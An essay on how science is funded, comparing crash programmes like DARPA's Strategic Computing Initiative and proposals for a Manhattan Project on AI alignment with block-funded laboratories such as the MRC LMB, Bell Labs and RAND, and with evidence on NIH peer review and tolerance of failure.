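DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost $1,000,417,775.68, a figure Roland and Shiman obtained through a freedom of information request for their history, *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew funding before they finished, and it never gave them complete access to its records.

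The programme aimed to build machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. Robert Kahn, who still ran DARPA's computing office, pictured it as a pyramid, with shared equipment and services at the base, followed by faster chips, new computer designs, AI software, and finally intelligent machines at the top. Researchers would work on all the layers at the same time, using advances in each layer to develop the one above.

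Kahn expected applications to emerge from this work and didn't want to name them in advance. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would never pay for a programme described that way. He added a timetable and three military products: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy. Alarm in Washington about a Japanese computing programme, the Fifth Generation, helped him get the money.

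Much of the plan depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. DARPA wanted a general-purpose system that could handle any subject once someone supplied the rules. Its contractors built useful systems for particular jobs but never a general one. Computer vision research was just as disappointing, because researchers could not find a method that consistently turned camera data into a coherent picture of a scene. DARPA cancelled the driverless vehicle and the pilot's assistant.

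Other parts of the programme did well. The Navy used two of its planning systems. By late 1989 a speech program could recognise 1,000 words from any speaker with 94 per cent accuracy, at close to normal speed. The military used a logistics planner from the programme in the 1991 Gulf War, and some people said that this alone justified all the money spent on AI. DARPA also helped prove that computers could divide work among thousands of processors, which many engineers had doubted, although these machines were very hard to program. By the end, the programme's managers had replaced the goal of machine intelligence with speed. They moved the work into a government initiative on high-performance computing, and Congress never asked what had happened to the original promise.

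Roland and Shiman explain Strategic Computing's outcome by comparing the programme with Apollo. The Apollo spacecraft had more than seven million parts, but all existed or were within reach, so managers could concentrate on fitting them together. Strategic Computing's managers had to connect parts that nobody had invented yet, and they could not schedule their invention.

The state of the science seems to have mattered more than bad management. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, who was in charge of carrying out the plan, all left within months of each other in 1985, and budget cuts followed. These upheavals would have hurt any programme, but the speech researchers went through them and still met their targets, while the vision researchers missed theirs. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, Gwern also suspects that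 the time was "not yet ripe" for many of the goals.

DARPA guessed correctly that AI would run on many processors at once, but it was wrong about the software. Today's AI models are artificial neural networks that learn from data instead of following rules written by experts. Roland and Shiman mention a related approach, modelled on the connections between brain cells, which attracted interest in the late 1980s but faded before the programme ended. A planner in 1983 had no good reason to choose it.

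### Did these programmes fail?

Many scientists thought that verdict unfair, at least for the cancer programme. In 1982 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, told the cancer institute's director that the public was wrong to call the programme a failure. By then researchers had found that the cancer-causing genes in animal retroviruses had close counterparts in normal human cells. Mutations in those human genes contribute to many cancers, so work on animal viruses helped to explain human cancer even though the expected human virus never appeared.

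The programme's practical contribution was to supply viruses, cells and other materials. In an NIH oral history interview, one researcher remembers making antibodies for much of the 1970s so that anyone who isolated a virus could tell whether it was new. By the end of the decade, Robert Gallo's laboratory had learned to keep human T cells growing and had isolated from them a retrovirus that causes a rare leukaemia. The same techniques helped scientists identify HIV a few years later.

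It is hard to say how much credit the contracts deserve. NIH spent about $58 million on cancer-related virology through ordinary grants in 1972, more than the virus programme did, and some of these discoveries would surely have happened anyway. Bowen raises a similar doubt about Strategic Computing in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*. While DARPA was spending huge sums on AI, Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support, and Bowen wonders what the programme might have achieved if it had paid for networking research. Kahn had wanted networking in the plan, but a colleague kept it out until the late 1980s.

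The successful programmes built fields too. Gross and Sampat's study of patents, summarised in ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023), traced the effects of OSRD's spending into the 1970s. The cancer and computing programmes did build fields, but that is a weak argument for crash programmes, because a funder who wanted a field could have paid for the antibodies, the computers and the training without promising a vaccine or a robot. The best reply is that Congress would not pay for a technology base alone, as Cooper judged, probably correctly. But getting the money this way required promises that distorted the work and that DARPA later had an incentive to forget.

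Several features of these programmes lasted, and most of them have little to do with deadlines.

Zinder's committee criticised the programme but wanted the cancer institute to go on providing shared supplies of standard viruses, cells and animals. It also wanted to keep the programme's development and screening work, much of which it thought could never win ordinary grants. DARPA's equivalent of the shared supplies was MOSIS, a service that made chips to university researchers' own designs. MOSIS began before Strategic Computing and outlived it.

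Another is the common test. Charles Wayne, who managed the speech programme, created a standard library of recorded speech and had the teams run their systems on the same samples at annual meetings, nicknamed "bake-offs". AI researchers still measure progress this way, and it works where people agree on the right answer, such as which word someone spoke.

Stephen Squires, who ran the work on new computer designs, gave small sums to many ideas and larger sums to the ones that kept working as researchers scaled them up. The uranium project had grown in much the same way before 1942.

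In 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to develop Covid-19 vaccines, with the Manhattan Project as its explicit inspiration. Officials again backed several candidates at once, and they paid for factories before the trials had finished. Gross and Sampat consider it a success, though they would have preferred a broader effort that also covered treatments, testing and hospital practice. Like the Manhattan Project, it had a clear end point, since a trial could show whether a vaccine worked.

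### Calls for a Manhattan Project on alignment

Most official talk of a Manhattan Project for AI is about building AI faster. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that in 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and that the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in a speech. She thinks such nuclear comparisons are misguiding policy.

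The government has also compared its Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, to the Manhattan Project, but the mission awards grants by competition. According to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the Department of Energy picked 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in July 2026, and universities lead 168 of them. The federal commitment exceeds $5 billion, but it is not for alignment. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the White House's senior science adviser expects total federal research funding to fall in 2027.

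Calls for a crash programme on alignment itself come mostly from think tanks and online forums. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (May 2023) argued that there was little time for ordinary research funding to work, because in about two years users of a forecasting site had moved their estimate for an early form of human-level AI from around 2040 to 2026. A forum proposal, *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment*, describes an institute with hundreds or thousands of researchers and as much computing power as the leading AI companies have. It would hire some of those companies' best people, partly to slow the companies down.

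*Manhattan project for aligned AI*, a sympathetic forum post, identifies the main weakness by imagining a well-funded project that succeeds and asking what must have been true when it started. The conditions include a fairly small set of concepts and tools that give a broad roadmap to an aligned system, and agreement among managers and researchers that they need one. Physicists had something like this by 1942, but the cancer institute and DARPA had only money, staff and a goal.

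In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage likes the idea of a "CERN for AI", an international project named after the European physics laboratory, but thinks the biggest obstacle is that nobody has written a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and governments. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, reports that Schmidt and two co-authors warned that year that a Manhattan Project for superintelligent AI could backfire. They were warning against a race to build such systems, so their objection applies to an alignment programme only if it would build them too. An opinion piece in Common Dreams objects to the secrecy of the original Manhattan Project, which would be a serious drawback in a field that depends on outsiders checking each other's results.

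Gross and Sampat (2023) recommend OSRD's wider effort as the better analogy for some modern problems in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects*. For alignment, its early uranium work may be the most useful part to copy. Bush's committee paid several groups modest sums to establish basic facts, asked independent physicists whether the idea was sound, and expanded the work once the evidence had improved. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers what would happen if the US government took over the development of human-level AI, gives similar advice. Its first recommendation is to keep checking whether the project is on course to solve alignment. An alignment review would first have to agree on what to measure, whereas the physicists of 1941 could base their judgement on measurements of uranium.

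## What did laboratories with long-term block funding achieve?

A long block grant pays people to keep working without a deadline, whereas the cancer and computing programmes set deadlines for discoveries that nobody knew how to make. One of the best-documented examples of block funding began in 1947, when the physicist Lawrence Bragg had lunch with Sir Edward Mellanby, the head of Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC). Bragg asked him to fund a small Cambridge group that was using X-rays to study the structure of proteins. According to Wellems (2010), in *Optimism, Persistence, and Our Collective Crystal Ball*, Bragg admitted that success was unlikely and that even success might not help medicine for a long time, but Mellanby agreed to fund the group.

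The group began with two chemists, Max Perutz and John Kendrew. It outgrew a hut in a car park and the disused sheds of the university's physics department, and in 1962 it moved into its own building as the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB). In *Building for the future* (2013), Pelham, the laboratory's director, counted nine Nobel Prizes shared by 13 of its scientists, and the LMB lists three more laureates since then. The count is slightly generous because it includes Francis Crick and James Watson, who worked out the structure of DNA nine years before the new building opened, and Fred Sanger's 1958 prize, for work he did elsewhere.

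### How the Cambridge laboratory ran

The MRC provided over 80 per cent of the laboratory's money and set the amount for five years at a time, with almost £170 million for 2012 to 2017. The laboratory and the MRC agreed on a broad strategy, but Pelham and his division heads didn't give each group a fixed budget. A group whose experiment suddenly began to work could get more money without writing a proposal. Every five years the MRC reviewed the laboratory as a whole, so each scientist had a reason to want the others to do well.

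*Inside the Nobel Prize factory* (Connor, 2002) describes a laboratory where a typical team had three to five researchers, while some American teams had 20 or 30. Pelham, then the deputy director, told Connor that people in large groups tend to think along the same lines. Teams shared most of their equipment, and managers gave priority to requests for similar machines from several groups, according to IfM's *Study explores the strategy behind one of the world's most successful labs*. Perutz set up a canteen so that people would talk to each other, and when money for the new building ran short, he suggested leaving the locks off the doors.

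Perutz didn't want to be a director, so he persuaded the MRC to make him chairman of a governing board, which met rarely and, he wrote, "never directed the laboratory's research". The Independent's *Max Perutz* quotes him explaining that the board tried to attract talented young people and then gave them a free hand, while he went on with his own experiments.

The people in charge still had a good deal of influence over what scientists worked on. In the mid-1980s the laboratory was considering a permanent post for Greg Winter, who had developed a way to re-engineer proteins. Sanger, who headed the division, suggested that Winter would fit in better if he worked on antibodies instead of enzymes. Winter found a way to make mouse antibodies resemble human ones, which made them practical as drugs, and he won a Nobel Prize in 2018. Sanger's suggestion turned out well, but a young scientist hoping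 for a permanent post would have found a bad one just as hard to refuse.

### Twenty-two years on haemoglobin

Perutz came to Cambridge from Vienna in 1936 and spent his first year analysing mineral fragments from slag heaps, which bored him. A cousin suggested haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and a physiologist gave him some crystals of it, according to *Protein crystallography and drug discovery*. He started in 1937, when nobody had worked out the structure of a protein and many scientists thought it impossible.

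When X-rays pass through a crystal, the atoms scatter them into a regular pattern of spots on photographic film. To calculate where the atoms are, a scientist needs to know the strength of the wave that made each spot and its phase, meaning the point in its cycle at which it hit the film. The darkness of the spot gives the strength, but the film does not record the phase. Chemists could make up for the missing phases by trial and error for a molecule of a few dozen atoms, but not for haemoglobin, which has thousands.

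Perutz tried to do without the phases. He used a method that needs only the strengths of the spots and maps the distances between atoms. It took years of measuring spots by eye. In 1948 he wrote that the attempt looked "about as promising as a journey to the moon". In July 1951 he presented a model of the molecule to Britain's leading protein researchers. Crick, then his research student, spoke next and explained why the model had to be wrong and the method could not work. The Nobel Prize's *Cracking the phase problem* recounts that Bragg was furious and threatened to throw Crick out. Perutz took it better, because he had privately suspected the same.

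Crick had conceded that one method might work. A chemist in Glasgow, J. M. Robertson, had found the phases for small molecules by attaching a heavy atom that left the shape of the molecule unchanged. The diffraction spots stay in the same places, but some get lighter or darker. The differences show where the heavy atom is, and its position provides a reference for calculating the phases. Nobody knew whether one heavy atom would make a visible difference among thousands of other atoms.

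In 1953 Perutz received a paper from Austin Riggs at Harvard, who was studying sickle-cell anaemia. Riggs had found that haemoglobin still carried oxygen after he attached mercury to it, so the mercury had presumably left its structure intact. Perutz attached mercury to his own haemoglobin, and that summer he saw the small differences he needed. He expected to have the structure within a year, but it took six. A single heavy atom usually leaves two possible phases for each spot, so he needed several different heavy atoms. Kendrew used the same method on myoglobin, a protein about a quarter of the size, and overtook him, although he still had to measure around 250,000 reflections from 110 crystals. Both structures appeared in *Nature* in February 1960, according to *Wandering about allostery*. By 1970 Perutz could explain, atom by atom, how haemoglobin picks up and releases oxygen. By 2010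 other scientists had published more than 50,000 protein structures, some of which helped chemists design drugs against HIV and influenza.

By 1951 this work had taken 14 years and produced a wrong model, and a persuasive colleague thought the method hopeless. A programme manager could reasonably have stopped it. Kendrew recalled in his Nobel lecture that for years they had tried many approaches and none had offered real hope. The MRC's funding kept two experts on the problem until a usable method turned up.

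But the missing pieces came from Glasgow and Harvard, and another group might have put them together a few years later. Haemoglobin was also a well-specified problem, because everyone would have recognised the structure even though nobody knew how to find it. Some of the laboratory's other work had vaguer goals. Sydney Brenner chose a tiny worm to study how genes build an animal and its nervous system, and he and two colleagues won a Nobel Prize for that research in 2002. Aaron Klug, a former director, told Connor that much of the time "we weren't testing any hypothesis – we were just exploring", and complained that funders now practically wanted to know in advance what scientists would discover.

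### Bell Laboratories

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly, and its customers paid for research at Bell Laboratories through their phone bills. The laboratory therefore had steady funding as long as Americans kept making calls and no competitor could undercut AT&T's prices.

Mervin Kelly, who directed research at Bell Labs, wanted to replace the telephone network's fragile vacuum tubes and slow mechanical switches. After the war he formed a group to study how semiconductors behave, without setting a deadline for a replacement. In December 1947 two of its members, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, made the first transistor. The following year Claude Shannon published a mathematical theory of communication that he had worked on for years, largely on his own initiative. It showed how to measure information and how much of it a noisy channel can carry without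 error. In the 1960s Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found radiation left over from the early universe while trying to remove noise from a radio antenna.

Most people at Bell Laboratories did engineering and development, not open-ended research. The telephone network gave the scientists good problems and a quick test of their answers, because they could see whether a device worked in an exchange. That makes Bell a weak guide to problems that have no such test. Its research was also unusually public for a company's, partly because a 1956 settlement with the government forced AT&T to license its existing patents, mostly without charge.

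The arrangement lasted only as long as AT&T's monopoly. After the government broke up the company in 1984, the laboratory's successive owners cut back its basic research over the next few decades, and its scientists could not prevent this, however good their work was.

### RAND and nuclear strategy

RAND worked on air warfare, a problem that was both vague and dangerous. The US Army Air Forces set it up in 1946 as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, and it became an independent non-profit in 1948. Its contract called for research on air warfare in general and recommendations on how to conduct it. RAND's analysts proposed much of their own work and could turn down requests from the Air Force.

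Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and strategists disagreed about whether the aim was to win one, to prevent one or to limit the damage. Around 1950 Edwin Paxson made an early attempt to calculate the answer by looking for the bomber fleet that would do the most damage for a given cost. He arrived at a very large number of cheap propeller aircraft, many of them decoys without bombs. Air Force officers disliked the result, partly because he had put no value on the crews' lives.

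In 1951 the Air Force wanted advice from RAND on where to put its overseas bases. An ordinary consulting contract would have paid for a list of sites, but RAND's Albert Wohlstetter asked how many bombers would survive if the Soviet Union attacked first. He concluded that those stationed close to Soviet territory might be destroyed on the ground. He and his colleagues recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases mainly for refuelling, and the Air Force adopted much of this. The idea that an enemy is deterred only by weapons that can survive its first attack became central to nuclear strategy.

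RAND also produced methods that spread far beyond the military. Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming there, a way to solve problems that involve a long chain of decisions by breaking them into smaller problems. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher invented the game now known as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each act in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Paul Baran designed a communications network meant to survive an attack, and his idea of cutting messages into small blocks was one origin of how data travels on the internet.

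RAND's advice is much harder to judge, because nobody can say how much credit it deserves for the fact that nuclear war never came. Some of its analysts were among those who warned in the late 1950s of a Soviet missile lead, which satellite photographs later showed did not exist. RAND also depended on the Air Force, which had strong opinions. In the 1960s several RAND people went to work for Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and used its methods to argue against weapons that the Air Force wanted. Relations cooled, and RAND protected itself by finding other clients and taking on subjects such as housing and health.

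### Evidence from less famous laboratories

People remember the LMB, Bell and RAND because they did well, so their histories can't show how often block funding works. In *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science* (2002), the historical sociologist J. Rogers Hollingsworth tried to be more systematic by asking why some institutions repeatedly produced major discoveries in biomedicine while others, often richer, produced few. He identified the discoveries mainly through scientific prizes. The successful institutions tended to be fairly small and independent. They mixed several fields without separating them into strong departments, and their leaders had a good sense of where biology was going. His main example was the Rockefeller University, which had a large endowment.

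This describes the LMB well too, which is reassuring but only weak evidence about funding. An institution that wins prizes finds it easier to keep its independence and to attract people who will win more. These places had wealth, good hiring and freedom all at once, and comparing successful and unsuccessful institutions can't easily separate the effects of the three.

Wang, Lee and Walsh made a more direct comparison in *Funding model and creativity in science* (2018). Japanese professors had both block funds from their universities and competitive grants, mostly from a government programme. Wang and colleagues selected 9,558 papers published between 2001 and 2006, deliberately including many of the most cited, and asked an author of each how the project was funded. They received 2,081 replies and used about 1,400 from university and hospital professors. They counted a project as competitively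 funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the institution, which was true of three-quarters of the projects.

To measure novelty, they looked at which journals each paper cited together. For every pair of journals, they divided the number of times that year's papers cited both by the number expected if authors had combined journals at random. A pair that appeared 50 times when 200 were expected would score 0.25, making it an unusual combination. Each paper cites many pairs, so they ranked its pairs from most to least unusual, took the score a tenth of the way down the list, and used the negative logarithm of that score as the paper's novelty.

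They expected competitive grants to produce more conventional work, but on average they found the opposite. Competitively funded papers scored 0.35 higher, about a sixth of a standard deviation, after adjusting for field, team size and other factors. But results differed greatly between researchers.

| Researcher who led the paper | Novelty of competitively funded papers compared with block-funded ones |
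|---|---|
| All | +0.35 |
| Associate and full professors | +0.60 |
| Assistant professors | −0.34 |
| Men | +0.40 |
| Women | −0.55 |
| Seven leading national universities | +0.89 |
| Other universities | +0.25 |

The gap between junior and senior researchers is the most convincing. Women led only about 5 per cent of the papers, and the difference between men and women was no longer statistically significant when Wang and colleagues defined competitive funding differently. The difference between universities could easily be chance.

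Wang and colleagues also tried to test whether grants change research or only select it. They compared projects that had gone roughly as planned with those that had changed course. The overall advantage of competitive funding was about the same in both groups, which suggests that panels pick more novel ideas but don't make researchers more inventive. For assistant professors, the disadvantage of competitive funding was much larger when the project had changed course, perhaps because they felt bound to deliver what they had promised. Wang and colleagues admit that this test rests on "perhaps heroic assumptions".

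The study is also limited to published papers, and unusual combinations of journals are not the same as important discoveries. Block funding was much smaller in Japan than in Cambridge, with a professor and a couple of junior colleagues typically sharing around $25,000 a year. The results provide some evidence about the effects of modest, reliable funding for junior scientists, but very little about what happens when a funder supports a whole institute.

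Philosophers of science have used simulations to test whether modest, reliable funding works better than a lottery. In Shahar Avin's model, each point on a landscape is a possible research project, and its height is the project's significance. Scientists move towards higher ground nearby, and a funder decides which of them can work. A funder that relies only on peer review keeps supporting projects close to familiar ones. Avin found that a funder did better by awarding half its grants through peer review and half by lottery among proposals in unexplored territory.

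Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, points out that Avin's model replaces every scientist who fails to win a grant with a newcomer at a random place on the landscape. This gives the model a steady supply of new ideas that real disciplines don't have, since most new scientists train in existing laboratories. Sakamoto's version let scientists stay unless they went a long time without doing research, and added a small, equal grant for everyone. In many conditions, peer review with these baseline grants beat peer review with a lottery. The best balance depended on how easily outsiders could enter the field.

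In both models, scientists know how significant a project was once they finish it. On a poorly specified problem, real scientists often don't, so they may spend years on the wrong approach. That could be a reason to have more people pursue different approaches, but the simulations don't test this.

### Stagnation, favouritism and the institutes nobody writes about

The most common complaint about block funding is that secure researchers stop trying new things, and the Japanese data give it some support. Among the four combinations of rank and funding, associate and full professors using block money produced the least novel papers, and assistant professors using block money produced the most novel. The established professors may have grown comfortable. They may also have put their best ideas into grant applications and used block money for routine work.

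Favouritism is harder to measure. The LMB promotes many of its own people, which critics of such places call inbreeding. Rules could also bend for insiders. The MRC did not let retired directors keep working in their laboratories, but Perutz stayed by announcing that he had been chairman, never director. His colleagues were delighted and he did good research for another two decades, but a less gifted chairman could have used the same argument.

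Depending on a few powerful people is a related danger. Bragg secured the MRC's support for the group, but four years later he nearly expelled Crick over a point on which Crick was right. The LMB's governing board reduced this risk by sharing power among several senior scientists, including Crick.

The most serious objection is that failed institutes leave little trace. Science minister Patrick Vallance told the House of Lords in October 2024 that roughly one MRC unit had closed and one had opened each year (Hansard, 2024). Historians have written far more about the LMB than about the closed units. Nobody seems to have worked out what the typical unit achieved, which a funder needs to know when deciding whether to start an institute.

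Closing units is also the main reply to the charge that block funding causes stagnation. Vallance argued that without closures, things become "ossified" and new programmes never start. An outside review every few years can end block funding. King's College London's *A management strategy for scientific breakthrough* (2024) describes a study of the LMB's archives, which concluded that reviewing projects every five years, and ending some of them, was one of the reasons for the laboratory's success. The study covered a single successful laboratory, so it can't show which of the laboratory's habits mattered. Perutz's haemoglobin work would also have done badly in a strict review at any time before 1953.

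The MRC has gone further and is replacing its units. Its new Centres of Research Excellence each pursue a stated medical challenge for seven years, with a review in the sixth year and the possibility of seven more. The MRC argues that this gives researchers longer funding with fewer reviews. It also gives them much less core money, typically £3 million a year, whereas some units had received up to £10 million. Times Higher Education's *Nobelists urge rethink on MRC unit funding changes* reported that more than 600 researchers and support staff had signed a letter asking the MRC to reconsider. In Times Higher Education, John Walker, who won a Nobel Prize for his work at the LMB, called the plan a "disaster" for curiosity-led science. The LMB is an institute, not a unit, and in autumn 2026 it was still offering new group leaders long-term support.

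Reinhardt (2022), in *Fund Organizations, Not Projects*, suggested a tougher system in which the US National Science Foundation would spend $100 million a year for ten years on 5 to 15 independent research organisations that had already attracted private donors. An outside board would grade each organisation every year. One F, or three Ds in a row, would end the funding, while the best two could receive $50 million a year indefinitely. Supporting several organisations would reduce dependence on any one director, and the closures would leave a public record of failures. But annual grades could push researchers towards work that looks good within a year, which Reinhardt wants to avoid.

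Reviewers who can't agree on what counts as progress can still check whether other people use the work. According to King's College London, the LMB judged teams partly by whether other groups in the laboratory adopted their tools and methods. However, a group of like-minded people may also adopt each other's mistakes.

The length of a grant matters as much as the standard of review. A new MRC centre can get at most 14 years of funding. If Perutz had received that in 1937, it would have run out in 1951, the year Crick refuted his model. Fourteen years from 1947, when the MRC decided to fund him, would have been just enough.

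## Do investigator-led grants support unexpected ideas?

Scientists who depend on investigator-led grants must win a committee's approval every few years, whereas Max Perutz needed only one official, Sir Edward Mellanby, to believe in his work on haemoglobin. Their most common complaint is that committees prefer safe work. Good evidence supports a version of this complaint, but some of the caution comes from the applicants, who know that a failed bold project can hurt their chances of renewal.

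### How a panel scores a proposal

NIH is the largest funder of medical research that works this way. *Funding Breakthrough Research at the National Institutes of Health* (Azoulay, 2015) describes how the agency's system worked in 2014, using a fictional official but real figures. NIH's main grant, the R01, paid an average of $1.7 million over three to five years, and most academic laboratories in the field depended on it.

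Each application went to a study section, a committee of volunteer scientists who worked on related subjects. Three members first considered whether the project was important, novel and sound in its methods, and whether the team and laboratory could carry it out. Usually the full committee discussed only the better-scoring half of the applications. Every member then gave a private score, and NIH averaged the scores and worked out a percentile, which is the application's rank among those the same committee had read. The institute responsible for the subject paid for applications in order of rank until its budget ran out. Institute directors could make exceptions but rarely did. In 2014 NIH received 51,073 applications for research project grants and funded 9,241, or 18.1 per cent.

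The funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) argued in a blog post that averaging reviewers' scores hurts proposals that divide the committee. NIH reviewers score from 1, the best, to 9. Suppose all 20 members of a committee give a solid proposal a 3, while ten give a strange one a 1 and the other ten give it a 7. The strange proposal averages 4 and loses, even though half the committee gave it the best possible score. ARPA-E's programme directors, by contrast, tended to favour proposals that divided reviewers.

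Competition may make this worse. Open Philanthropy reports that the success rate for NIH project grants fell from about 30 per cent in 1998 to just under 20 per cent, because applications grew and the number of awards did not. Bruce Alberts, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and Harold Varmus, a former director of NIH, wrote with colleagues that low success rates had made applicants, reviewers and funders conservative. They know the system very well, but they had not measured this effect.

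Study sections also gave great weight to preliminary results, so the safest proposal was one whose main experiments had already worked. According to the science blog Nintil, researchers commonly apply for money to do work they have partly done, then spend some of the grant on whatever they want to try next. Project grants therefore give researchers more freedom in practice than their terms suggest.

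### Capecchi's third project

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked NIH to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked the first two, which built on his earlier work. In the third, he wanted to alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells by adding a matching piece of DNA, which he hoped the cell would swap for the original. The reviewers unanimously disliked this project because they thought the new DNA had almost no chance of finding its match in the whole genome. NIH awarded the grant but strongly recommended that Capecchi drop the third project.

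Capecchi put almost all his effort into it. Within four years he had strong evidence that the method worked, and when NIH renewed the grant in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Researchers now use his method to make mice that lack a particular gene, to learn what the gene does. He shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

The panel misjudged Capecchi's idea, and people usually cite this as evidence that peer review misses great ideas, but NIH still paid for the work. The reviewers trusted him because of his two conventional projects, and nobody made him carry them out. A DARPA programme manager would probably have noticed the change within months and might have stopped him.

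Capecchi's freedom was limited, because NIH would have cut off his money if he had not produced strong data before the renewal. Azoulay quotes him calling the decision "a big gamble" for this reason. Nobody has counted the scientists who ignored their reviewers, were wrong and lost their laboratories. The panel may even have been right about Capecchi's odds, since an experiment with a one-in-twenty chance of success sometimes works.

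### What the scores predict

The economists Leila Agha and Danielle Li studied whether review panels, on average, pick out the best proposals or simply favour famous scientists at famous universities, as Agha explains in Boston University's *Does Peer Review Really Work?*. Their 2015 analysis covered 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, they counted the resulting papers and patents and the citations to those papers.

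They compared grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year, adjusting for the applicant's earlier publications, experience, previous grants and university. Grants scored about 10 percentile points worse produced 7 per cent fewer papers, 15 per cent fewer citations and 19 per cent fewer papers among the most cited 1 per cent. Lars Lefgren, an economist at Brigham Young University, said in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

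Agha and Li left out rejected proposals, because receiving a grant affects what a scientist publishes whether or not the idea was good. Their results therefore can't show what the panels turned away, and a committee could rank ordinary proposals well while rejecting most of the strange ones.

The scores also left most of the variation unexplained. The median grant led to 116 citations and the average grant to 291, because a few did far better than the rest. In 2016 other researchers reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best fifth and found that the scores were a poor guide to which of these would do well. An earlier study of 1,492 grants at NIH's heart, lung and blood institute had found no relationship between scores and how well grants did.

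All these findings make sense if reviewers can tell weak proposals from strong ones but can't rank the strong ones. When there is money for fewer than one application in five, reviewers mostly have to rank strong proposals.

### The penalty on novelty

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, came closer to testing how panels treat unusual ideas. They took over part of a US medical school's grant competition for research on diseases of the hormone system. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators, some from outside the subject, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 short proposals, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators did not know who wrote the proposals or who else was judging them, and applicants did not know who the evaluators were.

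Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. The difference was 1.1 points on a ten-point scale across the range of fields in the group. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so the evaluator's closeness to the subject must have caused the difference. The researchers think that specialists notice more of a proposal's faults. The patterns in the data did not fit the other likely explanation, rivalry. If the closest specialists alone had set the scores, the average proposal would have moved more than 30 places in the ranking of 150.

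NIH's percentile system corrects for a committee that is harsh to everyone, because it compares applications that the same people have read, but it doesn't correct for members who are harsher on the subjects they know best.

Very novel proposals also received lower scores, and the penalty was about as large as the one for closeness. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by checking how many pairs of a proposal's standard medical keywords had never appeared together in a published paper. Scores rose as proposals became slightly more novel and fell only for the most novel ones. Panels' apparent preference for moderate novelty may help explain why Japanese papers with competitive funding were, on average, more novel than those with block funding.

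The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on closeness, because researchers can't randomly assign novelty to proposals. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that very novel proposals may be worse on average, in which case reviewers are right to mark them down. But a funder looking for breakthroughs cares mainly about the few that succeed, and an average score is a poor way to find those.

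Hiding applicants' names can't remove the penalty, since it appeared in an experiment where names were already hidden. Adding reviewers doesn't help if they share the same tendency. Replacing the specialists with outsiders would raise some scores, but Boudreau and colleagues found signs that the specialists' rankings were more meaningful, particularly among the best proposals.

### When should a funder tolerate failure?

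Even an open-minded panel will see few bold proposals if scientists are afraid to write them. The economist Gustavo Manso modeled this problem.

Suppose Brandt, the laboratory head who studies AI explanations, has two periods of work ahead and two methods to choose from. Her usual method succeeds half the time. The new one succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the idea behind it is sound and never if it isn't, and she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is sound. If she had only one period, she should use her usual method, because it has a 50 per cent chance of success and the new one has 40.

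With two periods, she can learn from the first. If the new method works, she knows that the idea is sound and can use it again with an 80 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the chance that the idea is sound drops to one in six, and she should go back to the old method. Trying the new method first gives her

0.4 × (1 + 0.8) + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02 expected successes,

compared with 1.00 if she uses the old method twice.

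Now suppose the funder stops paying her after a failure. If the new method fails, she can no longer go back to the old one in the second period, so the new method is worth 0.4 × (1 + 0.8) = 0.72. The old method is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so she chooses it.

| | Old method in both periods | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Funding continues after a failure | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Funding ends at the first failure | 0.75 | 0.72 |

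The funder loses because Brandt anticipates the cutoff rule and never tries the new method. The cutoff itself doesn't waste the second period, since the funder can give the money to someone else, who will succeed just as often with the old method.

A gain of 0.02 is tiny, but it grows with time because a sound new method can be reused. With two periods, the new method is worth trying only if Brandt thinks it has at least a 48 per cent chance of being sound. With ten, a 17 per cent chance is enough, even if she gives up after one failure. Capecchi's gamble looks much more sensible for someone who expects a long career than for someone with three years of funding. Ending funding after one failure doesn't always deter people, either. Over three periods, Brandt would still try the new method under that rule, because a sound method would keep her funded for longer.

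Manso's model is about contracts, and it allows for a researcher who does no work. A funder who forgives every failure also protects people who aren't trying. His answer is to forgive early failure, reward later success generously, and give researchers job security and prompt feedback.

Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015) used a different model, which Nintil describes, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that a funder looking for breakthroughs should start many projects and soon end those that show little promise. But they assumed the projects already exist and are waiting for money. Nintil objects that scientists write their proposals with the funder's rules in mind, so if they expect funding to end early, they won't propose slow projects.

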